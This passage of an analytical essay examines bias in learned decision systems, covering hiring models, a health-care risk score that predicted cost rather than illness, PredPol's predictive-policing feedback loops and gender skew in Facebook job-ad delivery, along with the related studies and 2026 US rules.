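The researchers also removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model. The share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Without data on race, the model no longer classed Asian applicants as so familiar, and it gave them larger bonuses for their less common work and educational backgrounds. Removing a sensitive attribute can evidently shift opportunities between groups in ways that are hard to predict.

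In a simulation, the researchers made Black applicants steadily stronger until every one of them would have been hired. The exploring model adjusted quickly. The ordinary model also adjusted, but much more slowly, because it selected so few Black applicants for interviews. So retraining can correct an error if at least a few of the undervalued people are interviewed, though the firm may turn away many good applicants in the meantime.

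The study has two main limitations. Neither model chose real interviewees, and after each round the researchers could update the models only with data on people the recruiters had also picked. The study also defines "quality" as receiving an offer from the company's managers and accepting it, so the measure includes any prejudice among those managers. Too few people had job performance ratings to resolve this problem.

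### A field experiment with software engineers

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) tested a learned system on real applicants. A large company had trained the system on past applications for software engineering jobs, labeled by whether the applicant got an offer. People who never got an interview counted as failures. This method made the penalty grow in the example above, so one might have expected it to entrench the recruiters' preferences.

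The system scored about 40,000 applicants and approved about 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. Half of these, chosen at random, got an automatic interview, while the other half went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment. Automatic interviews raised the share of approved candidates who were interviewed from about 50% to 80%, and the extra 30 percentage points were candidates the human screeners would have rejected.

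These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates whom both the system and the screeners liked, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were also more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, although Cowgill measured productivity crudely, by lines of code added and deleted. The gains came from less conventional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. The March 2020 draft leaves several comparisons blank, so its figures are provisional, and they cover only one job at one location.

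Cowgill attributes this result to the inconsistency of the company's screeners. A recruiter might repeatedly choose between two candidates, one of a disliked type who would pass the interview 60% of the time and one of a favoured type who would pass 30% of the time. If the recruiter's mood varies enough that the disliked candidate gets 40 of every 100 interviews, the records will contain 24 successes for that type (60% of 40) and 18 for the other (30% of 60). A system trained on these records will always pick the stronger candidate. If the disliked candidate gets only 20 of every 100 interviews, the records will contain 12 successes for that type and 24 for the other. The system will then always pick the weaker candidate and do worse than the recruiter, who picked the stronger one 20% of the time.

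Inconsistency in human decisions, which Franglen wanted to eliminate, can therefore give a learned system the evidence it needs to improve on the people it learns from. It also makes their decisions harder to predict, so Cowgill treats a very close fit to past decisions as a warning sign. The close fit at St George's should have been one too.

A firm could also get the missing evidence by following up the applicants it turned away. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a later field experiment, researchers tracked how applicants then fared in the labour market. An AI assessment predicted their success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters did.

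Cowgill also shows that a system's weights can be misleading about whom it helps. A program that takes points off for inexperience may still benefit inexperienced applicants if human screeners would have marked them down even more. Amazon's models reportedly counted the word "women's" against an applicant, but the Reuters article does not compare the models with Amazon's recruiters, so it does not establish whether women would have fared worse with the models.

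## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. This support should prevent some emergencies, but it is expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who will benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial score and found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, although race was not one of its inputs. Unlike outsiders writing about Amazon's project, they knew the inputs and label of the system they studied, and what later happened to the patients.

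### How the score selected patients

Hospitals can't directly observe how much a patient would gain from extra care. They assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they predict need instead, which is simpler. The developer chose total medical spending as the label for need. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's spending in the next year, with inputs that included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs.

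Cost was a convenient stand-in for illness because sicker people receive more care on average. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer called it a very efficient summary of a person's health-care needs and noted that many data sets already contain it. It was also the standard choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used scores in 2016, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are together applied by hospitals and insurers to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

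The researchers worked with a large academic hospital to study 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified them for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary-care doctors information about them and asked the doctors to consider whether the programme would help.

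### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

The score was roughly calibrated for cost, the label it was trained to predict, in both groups, though it slightly underestimated what Black patients would cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score was not calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions does not measure their severity, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. Based on earlier medical studies, the difference in blood sugar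 alone would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

The score could predict cost accurately but not illness because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Part of that gap reflects which illnesses people had, but it was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific conditions constant. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

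More data or a more sophisticated model would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, and a score predicts these costs perfectly. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000, a white patient needs three conditions to get in and a Black patient needs four, even though every prediction is correct.

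Leaving out race did not prevent this. Amazon's models detected sex from the wording of résumés, but the health score hardly depended on detecting race, because it used each patient's past costs, and someone who received little care last year will probably receive little next year. Adding race as an input would probably have changed little, since the score already predicted both groups' costs about equally well.

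The study does not establish why spending differed. Insured patients may still lack transport, childcare or time off work, and these obstacles affect Black patients more often because they are more likely to be poor. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of discrimination by doctors and distrust among patients, including a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. Whatever the reason, a sick person who gets less care has a lower recorded cost, so the score ranks them as needing less help.

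A simple comparison of selection rates would have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the hospital's sample but 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so the score seemed to favour them. Their average cost was also 12% higher than white patients' ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had 58% more active chronic conditions. As at St George's, which had a higher share of minority students than a rival school, the make-up of the selected group meant little unless one knew who should have been in it.

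### Swapping patients at the threshold

To estimate how many Black patients the score had missed, the researchers simulated a threshold that corresponded to the same level of illness for both races. They repeatedly swapped a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it who had more chronic conditions, stopping when the white patient was no healthier than the Black patient who would replace them. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

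Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) gives 46.5% as the share that an unbiased algorithm would select. That is probably too high, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a score selects four of nine patients, and the numbers below are how many chronic conditions each patient has.

| | Selected by the score | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 1, 2, 5 | 5, 1 |
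| Black patients | 5 | 6, 4, 2 |

The simulation could swap the white patient with one condition for the Black patient with six, and the white patient with two for the Black patient with four. It would then stop, because the white patient still selected has five conditions and the next Black patient has only two. The number of Black patients among the four selected rises from one to three. But a white patient with five conditions is still not selected, while a Black patient with four now is. Selecting the four sickest people regardless of race would give two Black and two white patients.

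The swaps only replace white patients with Black patients, so a white patient below the threshold stays out however ill they are. The 46.5% figure is a useful measure of how unequal the original threshold was. The researchers' experiment with different labels is a better guide to the effect of a score that a hospital could use.

### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and excluded race. They differed only in the label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions active during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. For example, those chosen by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs in the test data.

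| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The racial make-up of the top group varied far more, with the Black share nearly doubling between the first model and the third. A developer who compared only accuracy might have considered the three labels almost interchangeable. (The 14.1% comes from the researchers' own cost model, which they fitted to this hospital's patients. The commercial score, which its developer had trained on national data, gave 17.7%.)

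Predicting cost is defensible because care management is partly meant to save money, and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings. If saving money is the goal, cost is the right outcome to check for calibration, and the score passed that check. Health also has no single obvious measure to predict instead. Even a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, which people get by seeing doctors. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate their illness too.

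The argument from savings is weaker than it looks, however. According to the study, these programmes raise spending on primary care and help at home, and work mostly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. A programme meant to save money should therefore focus most on avoidable costs. On that measure, the model trained on total cost did worse than the one trained on avoidable cost, and barely better than the one trained on chronic conditions (18.7% against 18.2%). A hospital could have switched from total cost to chronic conditions and still reached patients with almost the same emergency and hospital bills.

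None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which is what the hospital ultimately wanted to know. Some very sick patients may already have excellent care, and the programme can't prevent every hospital stay. Finding out who benefits would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally in a randomised trial.

### What doctors' judgement added

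Enrolment in the programme did not depend on the score alone. Doctors reviewed many of the patients and could learn things from their records or consultations that a prediction of cost leaves out. They could have corrected much of the bias by using that knowledge to enrol the sickest patients.

About 1.3% of the yearly patient records were for people enrolled in the programme. The researchers compared this group with groups of the same size selected in four other ways. For two of these groups, they kept the hospital's actual enrolment rate within each percentile of the score and changed only which patients were chosen.

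| How patients were chosen | Black | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each percentile | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions within each percentile | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

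The doctors may have made no difference to the racial make-up of the programme, although Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that they corrected a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from a race-blind random draw, and the difference was far from statistically significant. The people enrolled also had no more chronic conditions than a random draw would have produced. Choosing the sickest patients within each percentile of the score would have raised the Black share to 26.9% and nearly doubled the amount of chronic illness the programme reached, without any change to the score.

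The doctors don't deserve all the blame for this. Enrolment also depended on administrative criteria, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home, and the simulations could not account for all of these. The doctors also lacked the researchers' model for predicting chronic conditions. Still, the result is a warning for any organisation that relies on staff to correct a score, as child-protection agencies do when they let caseworkers override one.

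The study can't show whether Black patients would have done better or worse if the hospital had used no score. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that audits should always make this kind of comparison. His team had compared learned systems with human decisions in public health, criminal justice and education, and found that the systems were biased, but less than the people were. Those analyses were unpublished, so there is little basis for applying them to this hospital.

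### The developer's reply and a revised label

The study did not name the developer, but Nature identified it as Optum, a health-services company in Minnesota. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information meant to help select patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

Optum had a point that enrolment depended on much more than the score. The enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs, whereas choosing the same number of patients strictly by predicted cost would have captured 10.0%. But the Black share of the programme was almost the same as it would have been under the score alone. At this hospital, using the score the way Optum said hospitals were supposed to did not remove the bias.

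Obermeyer and colleagues contacted Optum only after completing their analysis. The company then repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and showed that the finding was not limited to one hospital. Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the training process and the inputs, which still excluded race. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was an experiment on the company's data, and the researchers described using an improved score in practice as a goal for a future version. The 84% may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers measured success by illness, which the new label partly includes.

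Even so, the change only required training the model to predict a different variable. It didn't need the statistical methods that force predictions to be less correlated with race. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy and that the hard part is choosing the variable. Some established scores predict something other than cost. The Veterans Health Administration's score, for instance, predicts hospital admission or death, though admissions can also depend on access to care.

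### US rules on decision tools in 2026

Since 2024 a rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". It was issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health care. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, the rule covers tools that support clinical decisions, from software to triage flowcharts. It would probably cover a score that prompts doctors to consider patients for extra care. The American College of Radiology notes that health-care providers had until 1 May 2025 to comply and must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. It also reported that changing policy priorities, a major reorganisation of HHS and the removal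 of several online compliance resources had made the department's enforcement plans less clear.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the same regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The section on decision tools was not among them, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

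A second change is more relevant to cases like this one, in which nobody has alleged that the developer or the hospital meant to disadvantage Black patients. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the change is limited to Title VI, so it does not repeal the rule on decision tools. But the announcement leaves open how HHS will apply that rule to a score that causes unintended harm.

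Hospitals will also lose a source of information about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-records software have had to manage the risks of any predictive tool in the software and disclose 31 facts about it, including its training data, intended use, known risks and performance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a rule finalised in October 2026 removes both requirements from 28 December. The federal office responsible argued that clinicians rarely looked at the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule should address the safety of algorithms. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the disclosures mainly served the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Nonalgorithmic adds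 that the Food and Drug Administration does not review many of these tools, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as their only federal safeguard.

Disclosure alone probably would not have exposed the problem with Optum's score. The use of cost as a label was already publicly known, since the Society of Actuaries had publicly compared such scores by how well they predicted cost. A hospital would also have had to check whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. It could have done this with its own medical records, without the developer's cooperation.

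## Predictive policing and data that the system creates

PredPol, a company that grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), sold American police forces software that forecast where crimes would happen. Like the health-care score, it did not use race. Its only inputs were the type, place and time of past crimes. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), the company said that leaving out demographic information "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other systems.

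Leaving out race did not make the health-care score fair, and predictive policing adds another problem. Sending an officer to a street can add crimes to the street's record, which the software uses for its next forecast, whereas choosing a patient for extra nursing does not make that patient ill.

PredPol began when the chief of the Los Angeles Police Department sent a lieutenant to UCLA to look for research that might help fight crime. The lieutenant found P. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist, who founded the company with the mathematician George Mohler. In an early test, property crime fell by 9% in the division that used their algorithm and rose by 0.2% in the rest of the city.

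They adapted the algorithm from a model of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into squares and makes a forecast for each one:

predicted crime rate = background rate + a boost for each past crime there, which fades over time

If a burglary initially adds 0.08 crimes a day to a square's forecast and the effect halves every week, it will add 0.02 crimes a day after two weeks. The squares with the highest totals appear on a map as boxes 500 feet on each side, and PredPol advised officers to patrol them in their free time.

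### Reported and discovered crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways for a crime to enter police records. Residents report some incidents, for example through emergency calls, and officers discover others while on patrol. People whose cars are stolen will usually call the police, regardless of where officers were patrolling. But people are unlikely to report drugs in a stranger's pocket, so records of drug possession depend heavily on where officers go and whom they search.

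PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the company used crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves". Experts and police told The Markup that the data also included incidents reported by officers. Each department chose which crimes to forecast, so the mix varied.

### A simulated deployment in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what the algorithm would do with drug crimes. They needed an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police, so they built a synthetic population of artificial residents whose age, sex, race, income and home location match the census for Oakland, California. They then used a national health survey to estimate how likely each resident was to have taken illegal drugs in the past year.

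Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and across racial groups. Whitcher notes in *Quantifying Injustice* that the estimate was slightly higher for white residents than for any other group, at just over 15%. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac fed the police records into PredPol's published algorithm and made a forecast for every day of 2011. Places where Black residents lived were flagged roughly twice as often as places where white residents lived, and places where people of other races lived were flagged 1.5 times as often.

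The study simulated a deployment. Oakland's police did not patrol according to these forecasts, so the study observed no extra stops or arrests. The forecasts used the existing records unchanged, so the twofold difference comes entirely from the pattern in those records, not from feedback.

A second simulation added feedback. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, the researchers raised the number of crimes observed there by 20% and put the extra crimes into the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for flagged squares and the rest of the city widened. The 20% was an assumption, however, and the simulation left out deterrence, which was PredPol's main selling point. If patrols prevent more crimes than they discover, recorded crime in a flagged square could fall.

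Lum answered several critics in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. One objection was that the health survey locates drug users by their homes, though they may take drugs elsewhere. Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, not selling, and that most drug use takes place indoors. This is only a partial answer, since a patrol rarely sees what happens indoors. An even-handed police force would still mostly find drugs in neighbourhoods where people carry or use them on the street. But Lum also pointed out that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates.

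Another objection was that PredPol did not forecast drug crimes. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, MacDonald explained that the company avoided them because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That policy was sensible, but customers did not have to follow it. The Markup later found four police agencies that had used PredPol to forecast drug crimes between 2018 and 2021. The police chief of one, in Piscataway, New Jersey, did not recall any advice against it.

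### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues used a simple model to explain why such a system can fail to correct itself. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn holds balls marked A or B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district it names. If the officer finds a crime, another ball for that district goes into the urn. The balls stand for crime records, and A's share of them is the system's estimate of A's share of crime.

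Suppose that both districts have equal crime, but the urn starts with three balls for A and one for B, perhaps because the police used to spend more time in A. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that every visit finds a crime. The officer goes to A with a probability of 3/4, which raises A's share to 4/5, and to B with a probability of 1/4, which lowers A's share to 3/5. A's expected share after the first visit is

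3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 15/20 = 3/4,

which is where it started. The same happens with any number of balls. If there are *a* balls for A and *b* for B, A's expected share after the next visit is

*a*/(*a*+*b*) × (*a*+1)/(*a*+*b*+1) + *b*/(*a*+*b*) × *a*/(*a*+*b*+1) = *a*/(*a*+*b*).

A's expected share therefore stays at three-quarters however long the patrols continue, although A has only half the crime. If visits find a crime only some of the time, equally often in both districts, the process is slower but the expected share is the same, because visits that find nothing leave the urn unchanged.

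Three-quarters is an average over many possible histories. In any single history, A's share moves around at first and then settles, since each new ball matters less as the urn fills. Ensign and colleagues cite a theorem that gives the distribution of the final shares. If the urn starts with three balls for A and one for B, the theorem implies that A ends up with more than 90% of the patrols in 27% of histories and with less than half in 12.5%. About one history in thirteen ends within five percentage points of an equal split. A longer record would make the initial imbalance more persistent. If the urn started with 300 balls for A and 100 for B, A's share would almost always stay between 70% and 80%.

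By contrast, if the officer chose a district each day by tossing a fair coin, new records would come equally from both districts, and the old imbalance would gradually disappear.

The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, a fair allocation would send the officer to B on about 52% of days. In the urn model, B's share instead tends towards 100%, whatever the starting numbers. Each pile of balls grows in proportion to its size, like savings earning compound interest, and B's rate is slightly higher, so B's pile eventually becomes vastly larger than A's.

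"Enough time" may be extremely long, though. With 50 balls for each district at the start and one visit a day, B's share would average only about 59% after a century. Patrols concentrate faster if crimes are more frequent or the two rates are further apart. They also concentrate faster if the system discards old records, because each new ball makes more difference in a smaller urn. PredPol gave old crimes less weight and used a limited period of data.

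Ensign and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They used Lum and Isaac's data for the part of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, and another part with only seven. Estimated drug use in the first area was 1.6 times that in the second, which would justify sending it 61% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share of patrols approached 100%.

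### Correcting for where the police went

To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discoveries on purpose. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a record only if that ball names the other district. The more likely a district was to be visited, the less likely the system is to record a crime found there. The table shows how this works over 1,600 visits if three-quarters of them go to A.

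| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,200 | 400 |
| Chance of finding a crime on a visit | 10% | 11% |
| Crimes found | 120 | 44 |
| Share of discoveries accepted | 25% | 75% |
| Records added | 30 | 33 |

Without the correction, 73% of the new records would come from A, mainly because the officer went there so often. With it, the records arrive in the ratio 30 to 33, the true ratio of 10 to 11. The correction works for any division of the visits. If the officer goes to A with probability *p*, the chance of adding a record for A is *p* × 10% × (1−*p*), and for B it is (1−*p*) × 11% × *p*. Both contain *p* × (1−*p*), so their ratio depends only on the crime rates. As correctly balanced records accumulate, they outweigh the initial imbalance.

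Discarding records wastes data, but an analyst could get a similar result by keeping them all and giving less weight to those from places the police were more likely to visit. Survey researchers do the same when they have deliberately interviewed more people from one group than another. Neither method works if the police stop visiting a district altogether, because there would be no records to accept or reweight.

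The correction can also be applied to an existing product, because it changes only the incoming data. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to PredPol's algorithm this way, its forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio but remained noisy.

A more serious limitation is that the method assumes officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in A, they will find more crime there per visit, and the correction will leave this difference in the data because it adjusts only for the number of visits.

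### What reports from residents change

Residents report crimes in both districts, including the one the officer did not visit that day. In the urn model, accurate reports therefore prevent complete runaway. If crime is equal in the two districts, even a small but steady flow of accurate reports will eventually bring each district's share to half.

Some error remains if crime rates differ. Suppose they are 10% in district A and 20% in district B, and the system counts reports and discoveries equally. The formula in Ensign and colleagues then gives B 73% of the patrols in the long run, instead of the 67% it should get. Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that reports do not remove the problem, but an excess of six percentage points is far less serious than sending every patrol to one district.

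Real crime reports are less reliable. According to official surveys cited by The Markup, victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes to the police in 2020. White victims were less likely to report violent crime than Black or Latino victims, and people earning at least $50,000 reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. Forecasts based on these reports could therefore send too many patrols to poorer neighbourhoods even if officers discovered no crimes themselves.

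Elsewhere, the error may leave people with too little protection. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, based on Bogotá, that used only crimes reported by victims. Two different forecasting models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

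### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a real trial instead of a simulation, which can only show what would follow from its assumptions. The trial ran in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, targeting burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Whether the algorithm or a human analyst produced the map was decided at random, and the officers did not know which.

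Across the three divisions, there were 5,470 arrests of Black, Latino and white people on the analysts' days and 5,325 on the algorithm's, adjusted for an unequal number of days in one division. Black people accounted for 41% of these arrests on both sets of days. The difference was large inside the boxes, however.

| Arrests inside the boxes | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 82 | 182 |
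| Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| White people | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 326 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Police made nearly twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, but there were also nearly twice as many reported crimes, and the number of arrests per crime was similar. Black people accounted for 56% of arrests in the algorithm's boxes and 49% in the analysts' boxes. The researchers compared the two conditions within each division and found no statistically significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. With so few arrests inside the boxes, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

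The trial is good evidence that switching from the analysts' maps to the algorithm's did not immediately change who was arrested, but it can't show that either set of maps was fair. If the analysts were already sending officers disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods and the algorithm did the same, the trial would find no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge both this limitation and their lack of data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

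The trial also did not test for runaway feedback. The two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions, so crimes discovered on one day could enter the records behind both. A bias that built up over the months might have affected both conditions equally and left no difference to detect. Feedback was also unlikely to be strong, because the trial focused on property crimes, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or crimes that leave more to an officer's discretion. The trial was also not an independent evaluation. The published version of their paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler were founders and directors of PredPol.

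A police force that drops its software must still send officers somewhere, so it is useful to compare an algorithm with current practice. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with traditional hot-spot policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers to places with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer on average and more accurate, but its bias grew faster, so it could do worse over a longer period. When the researchers trained PredPol's algorithm on all recorded crimes, the feedback tended to send more officers to white neighbourhoods, so the Oakland result cannot be used to predict which group a feedback loop will affect elsewhere.

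### What PredPol actually predicted

In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo, two news organisations, published the first independent analysis of PredPol's real forecasts. Reporters had found the forecasts on an unsecured server through a link on the LAPD's website. The final data set contained 5.9 million predictions for 38 police agencies between 2018 and 2021. The reporters compared the predictions with census data for block groups, which are clusters of blocks with about 600 to 3,000 residents.

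The Markup (2021) found that in at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the population in the most-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole. The same was true of white residents in only eight. The correlations between the number of predictions and a group's share of the population were weak, with a median of 0.16 for Black residents and −0.26 for white residents. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern, in some cases because the software targeted car parks and shopping centres in affluent areas.

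This is strong evidence that the forecasts fell unequally on different groups. PredPol's claim that it left out race had encouraged people to think this was impossible. The evidence does not establish that the forecasts were wrong, because the reporters could not check whether the predicted crimes took place, and accurate forecasts would also be unequal if crime were unequally distributed.

The founders had found a similar pattern. Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021) describes a 2018 study by a team led by one of them. The study estimated that PredPol would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers developed a version that spread patrols more evenly but was less accurate.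 PredPol did not adopt it, and MacDonald said it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

Selection by the health-care score was clearly a benefit, but more patrols can leave a neighbourhood better or worse off, depending partly on what the officers do there. A patrol may protect people from burglary and also expose them to searches and arrests for minor offences.

Only one agency gave the reporters more than a few days of data on whether officers had followed PredPol's predictions. Its records, which may be incomplete, showed a response to fewer than 2% of them. In the departments that provided arrest records, The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests. If officers mostly ignored the predictions, PredPol can't have done much to create its own data, even if the urn model is right about a force that follows every forecast.

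Police activity could still shape the forecasts even when the software had not directed it. At Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, police made 121 arrests in under three years. The department's deputy chief told The Markup that these incidents and emergency calls went into PredPol's algorithm, which produced 2,900 predictions for the complex in 29 months. The deputy chief said officers were there because of other police programmes, not PredPol, but called the software's pattern "bias by proxy".

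### Use and regulation by late 2026

The LAPD stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing its budget, after its inspector general could not determine whether the software worked. By the end of 2021, only 15 of the 38 agencies were still customers, and two of those had stopped using the software. By then the company had renamed itself Geolitica, and it closed at the end of 2023. Forecasting has continued within larger products, as law professor Andrew Ferguson told The Markup it would. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still described the method as promising if police check whether their tools work and use them with safeguards.

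Some newer uses concern people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt relayed a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. A loop could form here too if the units learned from what the police found, because they would get no data on drivers who weren't stopped.

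Regulation has focused mainly on predictions about people. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software that predicts where crime will happen, as PredPol's did, generally falls outside that ban. Some American cities have gone further. Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's earliest customers, banned predictive policing in 2020.

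## Job advertisements meant for everyone and shown mostly to one sex

An advertising platform gets feedback every time someone clicks on an ad or scrolls past it, and it uses that feedback to choose who sees the ad next. An employer can therefore ask for a job ad to go to everyone and find that the platform has shown it mostly to men.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) describe a field test with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). They ran the same Facebook ad, offering "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries and targeted both men and women aged 18 and over. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, or 28% more often to men. The gap was widest, at 45%, among people aged 35 to 44. Women who saw the ad also tended to see it more times than men did, so the gap in the number of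 people reached was even larger.

Women clicked on the ad more often than men, 0.167% of the time on average compared with 0.131%, so a lack of interest does not explain why fewer women saw it. Facebook did not lack female users, and the gap was no larger in countries where fewer women had jobs or schooling. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the most likely reason was price, because other advertisers pay more to reach women.

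### How a platform chooses who sees an ad

1. The advertiser supplies the ad, a budget and a description of the people who may see it. The platform usually bids on the advertiser's behalf.
2. When someone opens Facebook, the platform gathers the ads whose audience includes that person.
3. It predicts how likely the person is to respond to each ad, for example by clicking.
4. It holds an auction, in which each ad gets a score and the highest score wins.
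5. It records the person's response and uses it to update later predictions.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for the score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

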